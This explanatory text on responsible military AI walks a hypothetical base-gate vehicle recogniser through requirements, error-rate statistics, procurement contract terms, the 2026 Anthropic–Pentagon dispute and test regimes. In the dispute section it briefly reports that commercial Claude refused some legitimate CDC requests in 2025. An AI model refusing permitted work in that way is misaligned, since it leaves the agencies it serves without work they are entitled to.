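Work on the vehicle recogniser starts with defining its use. The software will mark vehicles on the paved road to the base gate, in daylight and without snow, and a guard will look at every mark. Engineers call such a set of conditions the operational design domain. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, has worksheets for this stage. DIU's *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review* describes how the worksheets help suppliers and programme managers define the problem an AI system is meant to solve.

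The team then asks who may be harmed. Drivers and passengers may be stopped or shot if the software marks them wrongly, and guards may die if it misses an attacker. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has a toolkit for recording such concerns. In CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, teams write each one as a "statement of concern" of as little as a sentence or two, then add its estimated impact, its likelihood and options for reducing it. A statement for the recogniser might be: "The training pictures contain few farm lorries, so the software may mark them as hostile, most often at harvest time."

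These concerns involve several values, including the safety of passers-by, the safety of the base and equal treatment of road users. The UK Ministry of Defence expects that teams will have to balance its principles against one another in almost every project.

The team next divides tasks between the software, the guard and the commander. It has to do this before setting an acceptable error rate, because the rate means little until the team knows what follows an error. Four wrong marks a day may be acceptable if each leads to a second look through binoculars, but would be indefensible if each fired a gun.

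Now the team can write the requirement:

*In daylight, without snow, on the paved approach road, the software shall mark as hostile at most 1% of civilian vehicles. In any other conditions it shall refer every vehicle to the guard without a mark.*

In symbols, the requirement is P(marked hostile | civilian) ≤ 0.01 within the named conditions. CDAO asks for a method of assessment and benchmarks of success and failure for every requirement, so the team also has to say how much evidence is enough. If it wants 95% confidence, it could test 299 randomly chosen civilian vehicles and require no false marks, because the chance of that result would be only 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%, if the true rate were exactly 1%. A run with one false mark would have to be longer to give the same confidence.

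The referral clause would be safer if it relied on a clock, a light meter and a guard who can see snow, rather than on the software's own assessment of whether conditions are familiar. The Dutch practitioners whom Schipper interviewed warned that software may report high confidence in a wrong assessment.

In ordinary software, engineers break a requirement like this into smaller ones and trace each to the code that fulfils it. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that this tracing often fails with machine learning. The recogniser has no line of code that classifies a bread van as civilian. JSP 936 therefore requires the team to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent. So the 1% limit leads to further requirements, such as a minimum number of farm lorries in the training pictures and a separate set of pictures for independent verification.

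Finally, the team records its reasons. Suppose it set the false-alarm limit at 1% because 400 civilian vehicles use the road each day and the guards can properly recheck four of them. If traffic later rises to 2,000 vehicles, the software can still meet its requirement while producing 20 false alarms a day. Staff need the recorded reason to know that the limit should now be 0.2%, because without it they could mistake 1% for a fixed property of the software.

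Such records can take several forms. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, organises them around explicit claims about a system, each tied to evidence such as test reports or the origin of the training data. A model card is a shorter document that accompanies a model. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) turns existing ethical guidelines into a list of what such documentation should cover. CDAO wants teams to check after fielding that the task specification is still valid, which is much easier if they can see what its writers assumed.

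### What the number leaves out

A recogniser that never marks anything as hostile meets the 1% limit. The team therefore needs a second limit, on the share of hostile vehicles that the software misses. Lowering the confidence threshold reduces missed attackers but marks more civilians as hostile. At one threshold, the software might mark 1% of civilians and miss 20% of attackers, while at a lower threshold it might mark 3% of civilians and miss only 5% of attackers. The miss rate is also harder to measure because hostile vehicles are rare. The army would have to stage attacks with its own drivers, who may not behave like real bombers.

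An average error rate can hide unequal treatment. Suppose 40 of the 400 daily vehicles are farm lorries, and the software wrongly marks three lorries and one other vehicle. The overall error rate is exactly 1%, but it is 7.5% for lorries and about 0.3% for everyone else. If the lorries all come from one village, its people bear three quarters of the errors. A separate limit for each type of vehicle would expose this, though rare types take a long time to check. With two ambulances a day, it would take more than ten weeks to show with 95% confidence that the software wrongly marks no more than 2% of them, even if it made no mistakes.

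Knowing the limit also does little to help the guard judge how far to trust a mark. If one hostile vehicle comes each month, the software will produce about 120 false alarms a month and at most one true one. More than 99% of its marks will be wrong even though the software meets the requirement, and a guard who notices this may start to ignore them.

Under the referral clause, software could achieve a low error rate by referring every difficult vehicle to the guard. It would then be of little use, so the team may also have to limit referrals within the named conditions.

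For all five US principles, an invented set of requirements might look like this:

| Principle | Requirement for the recogniser | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | A named officer approves the confidence threshold and every change to it | Inspect the signed record |
| Equitable | The software wrongly marks at most 2% of any type of civilian vehicle | Count errors by type |
| Traceable | For every mark, the software stores the picture, the score and the model version | Reconstruct fifty old marks |
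| Reliable | The software meets the limits on false marks, missed attackers and referrals | Run a trial with ordinary guards and staged attackers |
| Governable | A guard can switch off the marks within five seconds and keep the gate working | Time guards in a drill |

### Finding the values and the cases

This example included the farm lorries from the start, but a real team has to discover them. One way to do so is value-sensitive design, which the information scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s on. It combines three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual part, designers work out who will use a system, who else it will affect, and which values are at stake. In the empirical part, they question or observe those people to learn what the values mean in practice. In the technical part, they examine how particular features support or hinder each value. They go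 back and forth between the three as they learn more.

Interviews along the road might reveal that neighbours who see a driver pulled aside suspect the driver of being a bomber. The recogniser's error rates would not measure that harm, but using a lay-by out of public view might reduce it. The method does not settle which value should take priority when two conflict, and people who live beside a military base may have good reasons not to speak frankly to the recogniser's designers.

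Similarly, the UK Ministry of Defence's rules on human-centred design in JSP 936 require teams to involve users in developing and testing a system, including after retraining. A footnote defines "users" to include people who come into contact with the system or are affected by it, which, read literally, covers the drivers on the road.

A team can also derive requirements from scenarios. It writes a short story about the system in use, stops at each decision, and asks what the system would have to do for the story to end acceptably. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, uses invented scenarios to apply ethical principles. It first merges several lists of principles, including the American one, into five: traceability, proportionality, governability,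 responsibility and reliability. Proportionality here includes weighing a threat against the risks of the response. The paper puts bias under reliability instead of keeping it as a separate principle.

In the engineers' submarine scenario, an officer studies periscope pictures using image-recognition software, which identifies two vessels as civilian but cannot classify a third. In their demonstration with a picture of a whaling boat, the classifier gave 28% to "training ship", which they treat as a rather civilian class, and 20% to "patrol boat", a military one. It was trained on a database of fighting ships, so its difficulty with a whaler is not surprising. The screen displays a warning that a wrong choice could endanger the submarine or civilians, and a heat map shows that the front of the boat raised the military score. The officer zooms in, recognises a harpoon, and orders the submarine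 to dive to avoid a collision.

Their second scenario is close to the recogniser's. Software watching a military camp detects a group of people approaching but cannot tell whether they are playing, running or digging. It recommends getting more information, and closer cameras show children at play. The software then suggests asking the local police to lead the children away. Meanwhile, the cameras show armed people in a truck heading for the camp, and the software recommends stronger measures. In the third scenario, an enemy armoured vehicle stops near a school, and a chat assistant tells the operator that the rules do not allow an attack there.

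Each story yields a usable idea for a requirement. The whaling boat story, for example, could lead a team to require that the software not choose between "civilian" and "military" when the scores are close. The scores in that story differed by eight percentage points, but Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB do not say how small a gap should trigger the warning. They also ask for "adequate false alarm rates" without defining "adequate", so a tester could not fail any system on that basis.

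The human in the scenarios also makes the right decision every time. The scenarios show that existing techniques could support the principles, but the engineers did not test those techniques on officers under pressure. To get requirements from the submarine story, a team should write a second version in which fog hides the harpoon or the officer mistakes it for a gun.

### Who decides, and how a requirement goes back

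The choice between stopping 1% of civilians and stopping 3% trades the safety of drivers against the safety of soldiers. Developers know best which trade-offs the model can achieve, but that knowledge doesn't settle which one is right. They face neither risk, and drivers and soldiers cannot vote them out or discipline them. A contractor also has a commercial reason to prefer whichever limit its model already meets.

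The UK Ministry of Defence assigns such decisions by ethical risk. The organisation running a project can approve minor and moderate risks, major risks need defence-level oversight, and severe and critical risks go to one of the ministry's most senior officials or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. If the team counts the guard's second look as a safeguard, the recogniser's rating falls and a more junior person approves it. That would be the wrong level of approval if guards accept whatever the screen shows.

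Developers still need a way to object to a requirement. Suppose the contractor cannot get the rate below 3% at dusk. It should report the measured rate, the conditions and the options. The base could install floodlights, the guards could take over at dusk, or the army could accept a higher limit or abandon the system. The contractor can estimate the cost of each option, but whoever owns the requirement should choose.

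JSP 936 provides several ways to add requirements or depart from them. When AI introduces a new hazard, the team must report it to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system, who turn it into a further requirement. If a team cannot comply with part of the directive, it may "tailor" it, but must assess and manage the added risk. Plans should also explain how people will agree on deviations and waivers. A waiver can show where a project falls short, but only to people who read it. If it is filed away and the written requirement stays at 1%, the next commander will wrongly believe that the software meets that limit.

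The directive describes an ideal more than current practice. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a 2026 report in which Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identify eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including the adequacy of evidence. In the United States, some developers may have had no requirement to send back. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), respondents for four of the ten military AI uses in an audit reported no requirements matching the department's Responsible AI tenets.

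### Do numbers give a false sense of precision?

A critic could object that the 1% limit makes a moral question look like a solved technical one. The figure came from the number of cars the guards can check, not from an ethical theory. Once it is in a specification, officials may treat four wrongly marked drivers a day as permitted and stop asking about fear, humiliation or lost trade, which the figure does not measure.

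Some researchers who favour measurement accept part of this. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), on language models in military decision-making, calls benchmarks necessary but insufficient, because they cannot settle questions of moral responsibility, lawful action or human dignity. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a division of labour for simulations that search through many possible plans. Where a measure can stand in for an ethical principle, the software uses it. Harm to non-combatants, for instance, might be split into physical, functional, economic, psychological and social harm. The commander considers the principles that have no workable measure before choosing the final plan. This is sensible, but if the software discards most plans on the measurable criteria, the commander may never see the plan that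 best satisfies the other principles.

But leaving the number out of the specification does not remove the threshold. An engineer will then set it alone, and the drivers, the commander and the legislature cannot challenge a figure they have never seen. In Verdiesen's aircraft example, the audit committee could catch the averaging error because somebody had written down the 99% limit.

The reply seems right for error rates. It is weaker for harms such as humiliation, because the software has no hidden threshold to expose, and an invented score could mislead more than a plain sentence would. The reply also shows only that people can review a written limit, not that they will. Adding a note beneath the figure in the specification could make a review more likely: "We chose this limit because the guards can check four cars a day. It does not account for fear or lost trade. The base commander reviews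 it every three months and whenever traffic changes."

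## Procurement: what a contract lets a military learn and change

A base commander whose vehicle recogniser keeps marking farm lorries as hostile can look up the 1% limit and see that the software has exceeded it, but the contract determines what the army can do next. The army may be unable to work out what went wrong if it has no right to the software's records. If the contract doesn't require the supplier to fix the fault, the army may have to pay for a new model or keep using the old one.

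### From one purchase to many

At the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, divide a typical military purchase into six phases. For the recogniser they might go like this:

1. Assessment of operational requirements. The army decides that its guards need help telling hostile vehicles from civilian ones, and asks whether a barrier or a second guard would do instead.
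2. Specification of technical requirements. It writes down the limits on false marks, missed attackers and referrals.
3. Exploration of suppliers and solicitation of tenders. It finds out what companies can offer and invites bids.
4. Evaluation, negotiation and selection. It compares the bids, preferably by trying the software, and agrees terms.
5. Contract and delivery management. It checks what the supplier delivers and pays for it.
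6. Review. It asks whether the recogniser gave the guards what they needed.

In a linear purchase, also called a waterfall, the army finishes each phase before it starts the next. This works tolerably well for hardware, but it is slow. Planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. By contrast, representatives of the American defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that product timelines in the AI sector are measured in weeks or months.

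Linear procurement is slow, and its lessons come in phase six, after the supplier has delivered and the army has paid, so they can improve only the next purchase. It also relies on an acceptance test at delivery. Goussac and Boulanin explain that such tests rest on the assumption that a machine behaves predictably and that engineers can trace its failures to a cause. Trials of a machine-learning system cover only some of the situations it will meet, and engineers may not be able to tell why it failed in one of them. Passing a single test at delivery is therefore a weak reason to treat the purchase as finished.

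The software engineer Barry Boehm proposed an alternative in the 1980s, the spiral model, in which the army goes through the phases repeatedly. It buys a version that is good enough for limited use, watches how it performs, and specifies the next version accordingly. The first recogniser might work only in daylight. While it is in service, the base collects pictures taken at dusk for use in the second version. In each cycle, the army can change a requirement or give up the project. But somebody has to decide what the first version can do without, and if they leave out logging, the army will have little to learn from when it specifies the second.

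An army can also buy AI as a service. The supplier then provides a stream of updates, usually through a cloud platform, instead of a finished product. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) audited 13 purchases at four US agencies and found that most of the contracts were for services. Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated systems in the sample said the quality of a supplier's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms.

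A service contract can shorten repairs, but it can also let the supplier change the model faster than the army can test it. Suppose the supplier replaces the recogniser's model every two weeks. Checking the 2% limit on wrongly marked ambulances takes more than ten weeks of traffic at the gate, so the supplier would have replaced the model five times before the army finished. The contract therefore has to let the army hold back updates, or the army has to keep a library of ambulance pictures so that it can test each new version immediately.

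### What each term opens or closes

Goussac and Boulanin call the contracting stage critical because it settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. The table shows how the seven kinds of contract term that matter most for feedback apply to the recogniser.

| Contract term | What the army can do with it | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to test results and logs | Compare the supplier's claims with errors at the gate | Guards know that a mark was wrong, but nobody can reconstruct it |
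| Rights to data | Give the gate's pictures and the guards' corrections to any contractor | Only the original supplier can learn from the base's experience |
| Independent testing | Try the software on pictures the supplier has never seen | The army has to accept the supplier's figures |
| Notice of model changes | Retest a new version before guards rely on it | The model the army tested disappears overnight |
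| Performance monitoring | See the error rate for lorries rise at harvest time | Drift goes unnoticed until somebody gets hurt |
| Duty to repair | Demand a correction by a set date at an agreed price | A known fault lasts until the next contract |
| Right to suspend or leave | Switch the software off, stop paying and find another supplier | The supplier has little reason to hurry |

Negotiators cannot safely trade these terms away one by one, because most of them are of little use alone. A duty to repair has little force unless the contract also contains the 1% limit and a way to measure it. The army can learn from monitoring that lorries are causing trouble, but the supplier needs the pictures to fix it. The right to leave puts pressure on a supplier only if the army can take its pictures and corrections along, because both sides know that a new contractor would otherwise have to start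 from nothing.

In guidance from April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget recommends that agencies test AI systems on data that the supplier cannot access and that closely resemble the data in actual use. If the supplier has seen the test data, a good score may only mean that it trained the model on them. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central buying agency, runs each chatbot model through a fixed set of tests, partly to find out whether a new version justifies its often much higher price.

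All of these terms have drawbacks. Suppliers guard their methods as trade secrets, and some will charge more or decline to bid if a buyer wants to inspect their software. For a small purchase, an army might reasonably settle for logs, notice of changes and a way to leave the contract. But it would be hard to justify leaving out any of the seven for software that helps a guard decide whether to shoot.

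### Thirteen purchases under audit

GAO reviewed 13 purchases, four by the Department of Defense, four by Homeland Security, three by Veterans Affairs and two by GSA. Its auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge. The military purchases were Maven, which analyses imagery to find potential targets for people to assess; Cyclops, a targeting aid for the army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle; Project Linchpin, which supplies AI infrastructure and testing; and an air force chatbot. GAO chose the 13 for variety, so they cannot be used to estimate how common a problem is across government.

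Officials at all four agencies and the Department of Commerce told GAO that they faced the same six difficulties. They lacked technical experts, struggled to secure rights to data and intellectual property, and found ordinary buying procedures too slow for AI. They also had trouble defining requirements and contract terms, testing systems before and after purchase, and predicting costs.

The Department of Defense first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as quickly as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliverables the project depended on. They have since written more specific terms on data and are adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. In a small-scale version of spiral development, they also began giving several suppliers small contracts and testing the results before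 committing to anything larger.

Two civilian cases come from FEMA, the US disaster agency. One of its systems assessed storm and flood damage from aerial pictures. FEMA had not obtained certain data rights at the start, so it could not share the results with federal and state partners who might have used them. For another system, which helped communities draft disaster plans, FEMA used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. Under its terms, FEMA could not require the supplier to test the software after the award. FEMA had retired both systems by February 2026, though GAO does not attribute this to the contracts.

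A high price can also keep a military from making changes. GAO reports that the army received proposals for the XM-30 that priced the AI licence at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The army refused and is looking for a cheaper arrangement. Had it agreed, it would have had to pay that much every year to keep the software working, leaving little money for anything else the vehicles' crews turned out to need.

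GAO's main finding was that officials mostly did not record lessons from AI purchases for other buyers to learn from, because none of the four agencies had a policy requiring it. Officials in charge of FEMA's damage system told the supplier that the model confused different types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They recorded neither point, and the agency renewed the contract for 12 months. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned a system for spotting signs of suicidal thoughts in survey responses because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. It kept no record of the lessons, although it had several other AI purchases under way for suicide prevention.

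GAO recommended that each agency require its officials to collect such lessons, including contract clauses that worked, and send them to a shared repository run by GSA. All four agencies agreed. Officials told the auditors that they each had to work out how to buy AI on their own, so there seems to be demand for shared lessons. It is less certain that a repository would meet that demand, since a buyer in a hurry has to find the right entry and believe that it applies. Most of the evidence is also officials' own testimony, and GAO did not compare purchases with and without good terms.

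### American and British reforms

Goussac and Boulanin describe how three countries have tried to buy military AI faster. Ukraine lets its units order directly from an online marketplace. The United States has mostly created alternatives to its ordinary procurement rules, while the United Kingdom has rewritten its own.

The main American example is Replicator, which the Department of Defense launched in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Defense Innovation Unit ran an open call for commercial technology and used agreements that fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard rules for contracts. Such agreements attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work, but GAO has found that they also risk reducing accountability and transparency. The regulation provides a basic framework for data and intellectual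 property, so negotiators who work outside it have to remember to write in the terms they need.

Replicator formally remained subject to the department's responsible AI policies and its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires realistic testing and approval by senior officials. A 2022 departmental plan also called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies for systems that the department cannot use in line with its ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin found no public explanation of how officials were to do all this within the shorter timetable.

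The British Integrated Procurement Model, adopted in 2024, limits equipment programmes to five years and digital ones to three. Under its default approach, spiral development, programmes are to deliver a "minimum deployable capability" quickly and improve it with experience. Experts are to challenge a programme's assumptions at the start. The Ministry of Defence has separately appointed senior officers for responsible AI in each of its main organisations. In November 2025 it began piloting an AI Model Arena, a platform built with the British company Advai that tests suppliers' models against the ministry's benchmarks.

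The British model gives buyers regular chances to act on what they have learned, and the Arena could give them figures that do not come from the supplier. But the model does not state how the ministry's commitments on responsible AI enter a purchase, so a team could meet its three-year deadline with a recogniser that keeps no logs. The American plan to write standard clauses comes closer to the wording that a contract needs, but it does not put those clauses into any particular agreement.

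Goussac and Boulanin think that faster buying and responsible buying can support each other. For example, close discussion with suppliers can help a military work out whether it needs AI at all, but it can also let suppliers persuade the military that it needs what they already sell. Their study draws on public documents, research literature, interviews and a closed workshop, so it is a better guide to what governments have announced than to what their contracts contain.

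### Who may limit the use: the Anthropic dispute

Suppliers can also write limits into contracts. In 2026, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a bitter dispute over whether suppliers should be able to restrict what a military does with their software.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth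 ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. It refused, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs and spies out of military systems. The department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude.

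The department's case is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the armed forces fight, and that no company should hold a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders expected, at a meeting in December 2025, that the department would call them in real time if it wanted an exception. If so, a commander might have to wait for a company's answer in the middle of an operation. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a department spokesman as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the restrictions protected nobody and only created doubt about who was in charge. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues similarly for the America First Policy Institute, a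 think tank, that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic replied that it accepted the department's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the limits reflected what the company knew about its models' abilities and failures. The company did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so requiring surveillance to be "lawful" would not restrict it much. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

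The record undercuts the fear of sabotage. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Each new version of Claude replaces the old one entirely, and cloud companies and the department test it before approving it for operations. A deployed model stays the same until somebody replaces it, so it cannot "drift" as Anthropic feeds it new data, which Michael had warned might happen. Its performance can still drift if the tasks or the world change. The same facts suggest that the restrictions were weaker than either side's rhetoric implied. They were only written terms, and Anthropic would have had no direct way of knowing if the department broke them.

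Buyers do have some reason to worry about refusals. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it, but a military unit under fire can't wait for a fix as easily as a health agency can.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws against it, and the courts reached different results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The court added that the department could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on the other law, upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's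 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding of "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a national-security risk.

At the hearing in May, two of the judges had worried that the model was unpredictable and a "black box", while the third saw no evidence of malice and called the decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s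 Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

These rulings concern the penalty and leave open who should set the limits. On that question, the two sides were partly arguing about different things. As the department's position implies, legislators should decide whether the state may conduct mass surveillance of its citizens, and a company is poorly placed to decide this for everyone. A company's limits also stop applying when the buyer changes supplier. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that on 1 May the department went from one approved supplier of advanced AI on its most highly classified networks to eight. A law would bind the department whichever supplier it used.

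Whether a model is reliable enough for a task is a technical question, and the supplier may know more about it than anyone. The software may do a task badly even if the use is generally lawful. Contract language permitting "any lawful use" settles who decides, but it removes one way for the supplier's doubts to reach the user. A contract could let the supplier raise those doubts without giving it a veto. The supplier would have to disclose the tasks at which its model fails, and a named officer who still wanted to use the model for one of them would have to test it first and record the reasons.

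### Do safeguards slow adoption?

Neither GAO nor SIPRI isolates how much time safeguards add to procurement, although people who want faster buying often treat them as a cause of delay. There is good evidence that buying is slow overall. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under the standard rules can take two years to award, and that approval alone can take up to one year. But these figures cover the whole procedure, including market research and paperwork unrelated to safety.

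Goussac and Boulanin argue that clear early requirements could save time, because suppliers would design for them from the start and avoid costly refitting. This is plausible, but they offer no case in which anyone measured the saving. Maven provides some support for the argument, since its officials had to write into later contracts the requirements they had left out of the early ones. But the department skipped those requirements to get Maven sooner, and nobody has calculated whether the later trouble outweighed the time gained.

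A more recent American case suggests that removing rules is not enough. The January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive testing and contracting requirements not set by law, and directed the department to adopt new AI models within 30 days of their release. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department then missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects and has not commented on their status. They add that its capacity to evaluate models has not grown with the number of suppliers. Nobody outside the department knows why it missed the deadline, so the delay isn't evidence that more safeguards would have helped.

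The objection is also stronger for some terms than for others. Independent testing does delay a system's use by soldiers, but logs, data rights, notice of changes and a right to leave mainly take negotiation. These terms are easiest to get while several companies are still competing for the contract. An army that asks for them a year later has less leverage, because only its current supplier can repair the software.

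To settle the matter, a defence ministry would have to record how long each purchase took to reach its users and how much time and money were then spent correcting it. The lessons GAO wants agencies to collect could include these figures.

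## Testing before and after fielding

An army that has the right to test its vehicle recogniser must still choose the tests and decide how much to rely on the results. Engineers test the software while they build it, ordinary guards try it before it enters service, and testers check it again when the software or its surroundings change. A good result can mislead people who assume it covers more than was tested.

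### Development, operational and update tests

Contractors and the government both run development tests, which give them feedback on a design, but only the government runs operational tests, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a December 2025 audit of US test policy. For the recogniser, the tests might look like this:

| Test | What goes in | What it can show | Who needs the result |
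|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Labelled pictures, simulated scenes, early versions of the software | Which vehicles the model gets wrong, and at which confidence threshold | Engineers, who can still change the model, and whoever owns the requirement |
| Operational | The finished version, ordinary guards, the real road, staged attackers | Whether guards and software together stop attackers and let civilians through | The officer who decides whether to field it, and the base commander |
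| After an update | The new version, the old test cases, new cases for whatever changed | What the update repaired and what it broke | Whoever can hold the update back, and the guards who will use it |

Faults are cheapest to fix during development, but engineers cannot find them all then. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change to an image can change a model's answer, and testers can't tell from the model's parameters which changes will do so. Developers also change their systems so quickly that test results may apply to a version no longer in use.

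CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, distinguishes measurement from evaluation in its slides on the guidebook. A measurement is tied to the model that testers measured, while an evaluation is a judgement about how the system will behave outside the conditions tested. For example, a count of three errors on 1,000 pictures taken in June would be a measurement. Deciding whether to trust the software in October would take an evaluation, which evaluators have to support with an argument.

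The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both sides measure the model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth to themselves and include unfamiliar and faulty inputs in it. For the recogniser, these might be pictures taken through a muddy lens or pictures of a type of lorry that appears in none of the other sets. The manual says this independent set should grow over time, so pictures of vehicles that the software misidentified last year could help test next year's version.

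Even a model that does well on all four sets may perform poorly at the gate. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. One likely reason is that guards expect trouble during a trial. A guard who examines every mark in a one-day trial with ten staged attackers may barely look up at the real gate, where nearly every mark is a false alarm. A realistic trial therefore needs long stretches when nothing happens, which makes it expensive. The manual also requires testers to assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers could make the software fail without warning and time how long a guard takes to notice.

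### What 300 vehicles can show

Suppose the recogniser wrongly marks none of 300 civilian vehicles, one more than the minimum for checking the 1% limit. If the true error rate is p, and the vehicles are an independent random sample, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

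So the testers can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 0.99%, which just meets the 1% requirement. A single false mark would have raised the bound to about 1.6%, and the testers would then have needed a run of 473 vehicles with no further error to bring it down to 1%.

The calculation holds only if the 300 vehicles represent the traffic the software will face. Since 400 civilian vehicles pass each day, the testers could finish before evening, but they would have seen only one day's weather and drivers. They would learn more by spreading the same 300 over several weeks. Even then, only about 30 of the vehicles would be farm lorries. If the software made no errors on those 30, the upper bound on its error rate for lorries would be 9.5%, far above the 2% that the requirements allow for any one type of vehicle. The testers would need 149 lorries without an error, or about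 four days' worth of lorry traffic.

None of the 300 vehicles drove through snow, so the result does not show how the software performs in snow. Under the requirement, the software must refer every vehicle to the guard when it snows, and the testers have to check separately that it does.

A test on civilians also does not measure how many attackers the software misses. If the army stages 14 attacks and the software catches them all, the army can be 95% confident, by the same calculation, that the software misses no more than about 19% of attackers of that kind. If the bombers then switch to a bread van, the 19% limit no longer applies.

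The result also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. The manual warns that repeated training runs on the same data may produce different models, so the contractor cannot argue that adding a few hundred pictures will make only a small difference. After retraining, the army has to check the 1% limit again on vehicles that the contractor hasn't seen.

Repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. A version with a true error rate just above 1% has nearly a 5% chance of passing the 300-vehicle test. If the contractor submits 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about even. Testers should therefore record the failures as well as the pass, and require a longer error-free run from a contractor who repeatedly resubmits.

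### Which changes call for which tests

Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful, and it would discourage useful repairs. The Department of Defense's manual leaves the choice to the programme manager, who must set criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding. The criteria for the recogniser might be:

| Change | Test before guards rely on the marks |
|---|---|
| The contractor retrains the model | The old cases, at least 299 unseen civilian vehicles, new staged attacks and a short trial with guards |
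| The army moves the confidence threshold | Both error rates, recalculated from stored scores; a trial with guards if false alarms rise |
| Engineers fit a new camera | New pictures from that camera, then a check at the gate |
| Engineers compress the model to run on a smaller computer | The old cases on the new computer, then a check at the gate |
| Snow falls, or a diversion brings different traffic | A test in the new conditions; until then, guards check every vehicle themselves |
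| Bombers adopt a new disguise | Staged attacks that use it |
| New guards arrive, or the screen changes | A trial with those guards and that screen; results for the model alone still stand |
| The army connects the software to a gun | Full development and operational tests, and a fresh legal review |

Regression testing is programmers' term for rerunning old cases. Comparing the individual results is more useful than comparing the totals. Suppose the old and new versions each wrongly mark four of 1,000 stored pictures. If the old version's errors were all pick-ups and the new version's are all ambulances, the update has made things worse even though the totals match.

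Changes in weather and new disguises are the hardest triggers for retesting to act on, because the software stays the same and no supplier sends a notice. Someone at the base has to detect the change and have the authority to order a test.

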